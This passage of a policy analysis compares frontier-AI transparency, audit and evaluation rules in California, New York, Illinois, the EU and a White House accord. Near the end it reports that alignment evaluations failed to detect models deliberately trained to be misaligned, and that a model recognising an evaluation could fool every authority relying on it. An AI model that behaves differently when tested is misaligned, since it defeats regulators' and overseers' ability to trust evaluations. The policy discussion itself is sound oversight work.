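New York's new office can also make rules, including ones that add reporting or publication requirements, so a developer's duties there could grow without a new law.

An EU test file is least useful for the summaries on internal use. Under the Code, the developer sends its Model Report when a model reaches the market, so the file may contain nothing about a model that only the company's staff and software use. Such models can matter a lot. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August 2026. The company's monitoring programs flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about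 50 of them.

The states require only a summary of the developer's own assessments, and don't specify what to measure. Pistillo and colleagues complain that companies now disclose such information voluntarily and sporadically, using their own metrics. They want a federal standards body to write a minimum standard, which companies could use in the reports that state laws already require. This seems sensible, because an official who receives a count of agents from one company and a share of code from another can't tell which has automated more of its work.

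### What an Illinois auditor checks

According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a July 2025 draft of SB 53 would also have required yearly outside audits from 2030, leaving time for the young AI auditing industry to grow. The enacted law does not require audits. Illinois revived the idea with an earlier start date, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a broader move from transparency to verification.

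Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor needs experience working with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but may require the auditor to read sensitive material on site without taking copies.

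The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The audit checks compliance with the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. As NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out, this means checking companies against their own standards. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to testing each new model on 20 hacking tasks. The auditor can ask for the logs and find that the developer ran only 12. But a developer that runs all 20 may still pass the audit even if the tasks are far too easy. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the audit covers it only as far as the framework does.

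An Illinois audit therefore does not replace the external evaluation that the EU Code requires, in which outsiders test the model itself. The audit and the evaluation could share logs and interviews. But a firm that did both would be auditing a framework that describes its own evaluation work, and it might be reluctant to criticize it.

Qualified firms may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or institutional independence. It suggests that firms experienced in fields such as cybersecurity auditing could learn what they need by 2028. That is plausible for access controls, but judging whether testers drew out a model's full hacking ability takes different skills.

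### One hacking test and one security review

A large developer has to use the same facts differently in the United States and the EU. For example, its EU file might contain a report that its new model took over a simulated company network, unaided, in three of ten attempts, and an outside review of how the company protects its model weights.

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Systemic risk, including large-scale cyberattacks | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
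| Trigger | Release of a model with systemic risk, and later changes to the risk | Deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model, and whatever the framework promises |
| Recipient | AI Office | The public |
| Publication | Summary, only if necessary | Always a summary, with redactions where justified |
| False statement | Fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

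The developer can reuse the logs, settings and score from the hacking test, but it needs a new argument about what the score means. If a break-in typically cost the victim $5 million, an attack would have to hit 200 companies to do $1 billion of damage, and it isn't clear that 200 break-ins by copies of one model would count as a single incident. The developer could correctly conclude that the risk is unacceptable under its EU criteria but not catastrophic under California's definition.

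A developer that writes both a Model Report for the AI Office and a public system card has to word the system card carefully. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, including in blog posts and other statements outside official filings. If a developer warned in its Model Report that the model might disable a national payment system but called the danger negligible in its system card, the report would be strong evidence that the card was misleading. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption would probably cover a developer that published a low score and later found a fault in its test software.

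California and the EU would treat the same security finding differently. Suppose a review finds that 3 of the 40 engineers with access can open the weights alone, although the company's framework promises two-person approval. In California that is a breach, because the company has failed to comply with its own framework. In the EU it is one weakness to consider in judging whether the protection as a whole is adequate. If the framework had never mentioned two-person approval, the finding would not be a breach in California but would be just as relevant in the EU. The EU duty also extends to the physical infrastructure, while the California framework need only cover the weights.

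To protect its cybersecurity, the developer can leave such findings out of what it publishes. It must then explain, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum penalty is $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. California's fine would barely affect such a company's finances, although a lawsuit by the state's Attorney General might do more damage to its reputation. Smaller frontier developers are also forbidden to make false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers.

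### The White House Accord

The federal government has preferred agreements with companies to regulation. The vice president stressed this preference when the White House presented its AI accord on 29 September 2026, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Six companies signed the voluntary accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It contained no dates until officials from the president's AI task force met the companies on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also covers that meeting.

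By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. There is no penalty for missing the first deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The companies also set a January date for board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

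The scope of the audits is still vague. To "monitor model safety" could mean repeating the hacking tests, reading the access logs for the weights, or checking that the responsible manager signed the required form. Companies are to hire their auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due, so an auditor who signs a contract in December may not know what those controls should look like.

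Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) calls for clearer rules, arguing that a credible audit market protects the public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The auditor who wrote it has an obvious interest, but the concern is reasonable. If the company chooses and pays the auditor and helps decide what the audit covers, firms that charge least and investigate least have an advantage. Illinois at least regulates auditors' independence, their access and the contents of their reports.

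A company that has to prepare for Illinois's audits anyway could hire an auditor who meets the state's criteria in December and give the auditor the same access. This would give the company a trial run a year before the state's audits begin.

### Should one authority accept another's tests?

All three states let developers meet some requirements by following other rules, but only federal ones. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains that a state agency first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's requirements. A developer may then declare that it will follow that document instead, and it breaks state law if it doesn't. In California and New York, this applies only to incident reports. Illinois would also accept federal rules in place of its framework and audit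 duties.

Illinois would accept only federal rules that require outside audits equivalent to or stricter than its own, so it is doubtful that the White House accord, which is voluntary, would qualify.

A different bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), went further. Introduced in February, it would have let a developer with a suitable safety protocol meet the conditions for protection from liability by formally accepting the EU's safety and security rules under Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice. The bill would have recognised this commitment without anyone in Illinois reviewing European test results. The law that Illinois enacted in July has no such clause.

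Authorities have good reason to recognise each other's tests as well. A thorough evaluation takes weeks, and evaluators are in short supply and learn little by repeating a test for a second authority. If authorities accepted one well-documented result, evaluators could spend that time on untested risks.

How much developers would save is less certain. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and cheaply vary the documentation, giving Europeans the full version and everyone else the minimum. If that is right, recognition saves little and the EU's influence ends at its border. The counterargument is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and building a different model for each market would be costly, so signatories will in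 practice follow the Code worldwide. This is more convincing for trained refusals, which are part of the model, than for the reports about them.

Few other authorities offer tests. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one, and found that only the EU legally requires model developers to conduct evaluations.

The main objection to mutual recognition is that an error in one test can mislead every authority that relies on it. Suppose a hacking test misses a dangerous ability one time in five. If three authorities each ran a different test with that error rate, and the errors were independent, all three would miss the ability only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2^3). If they all accepted the same result, they would miss it 20 per cent of the time, and their three approvals would look like stronger evidence than one when they were not.

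Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Every authority that relied on those evaluations would have made the same mistake. Separate tests wouldn't necessarily have helped, because a model that recognises one kind of evaluation can fool three authorities that all use it.

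The variety of tests matters more than their number. An authority that accepts a foreign hacking test could spend the money it saves on a different kind, such as a test on a network with active defenders. Accepting a foreign review of the weights is less risky, since a second team reading the same access list will mostly find the same names. But access lists go out of date, so the authority should check that the company hasn't changed its systems since the review.
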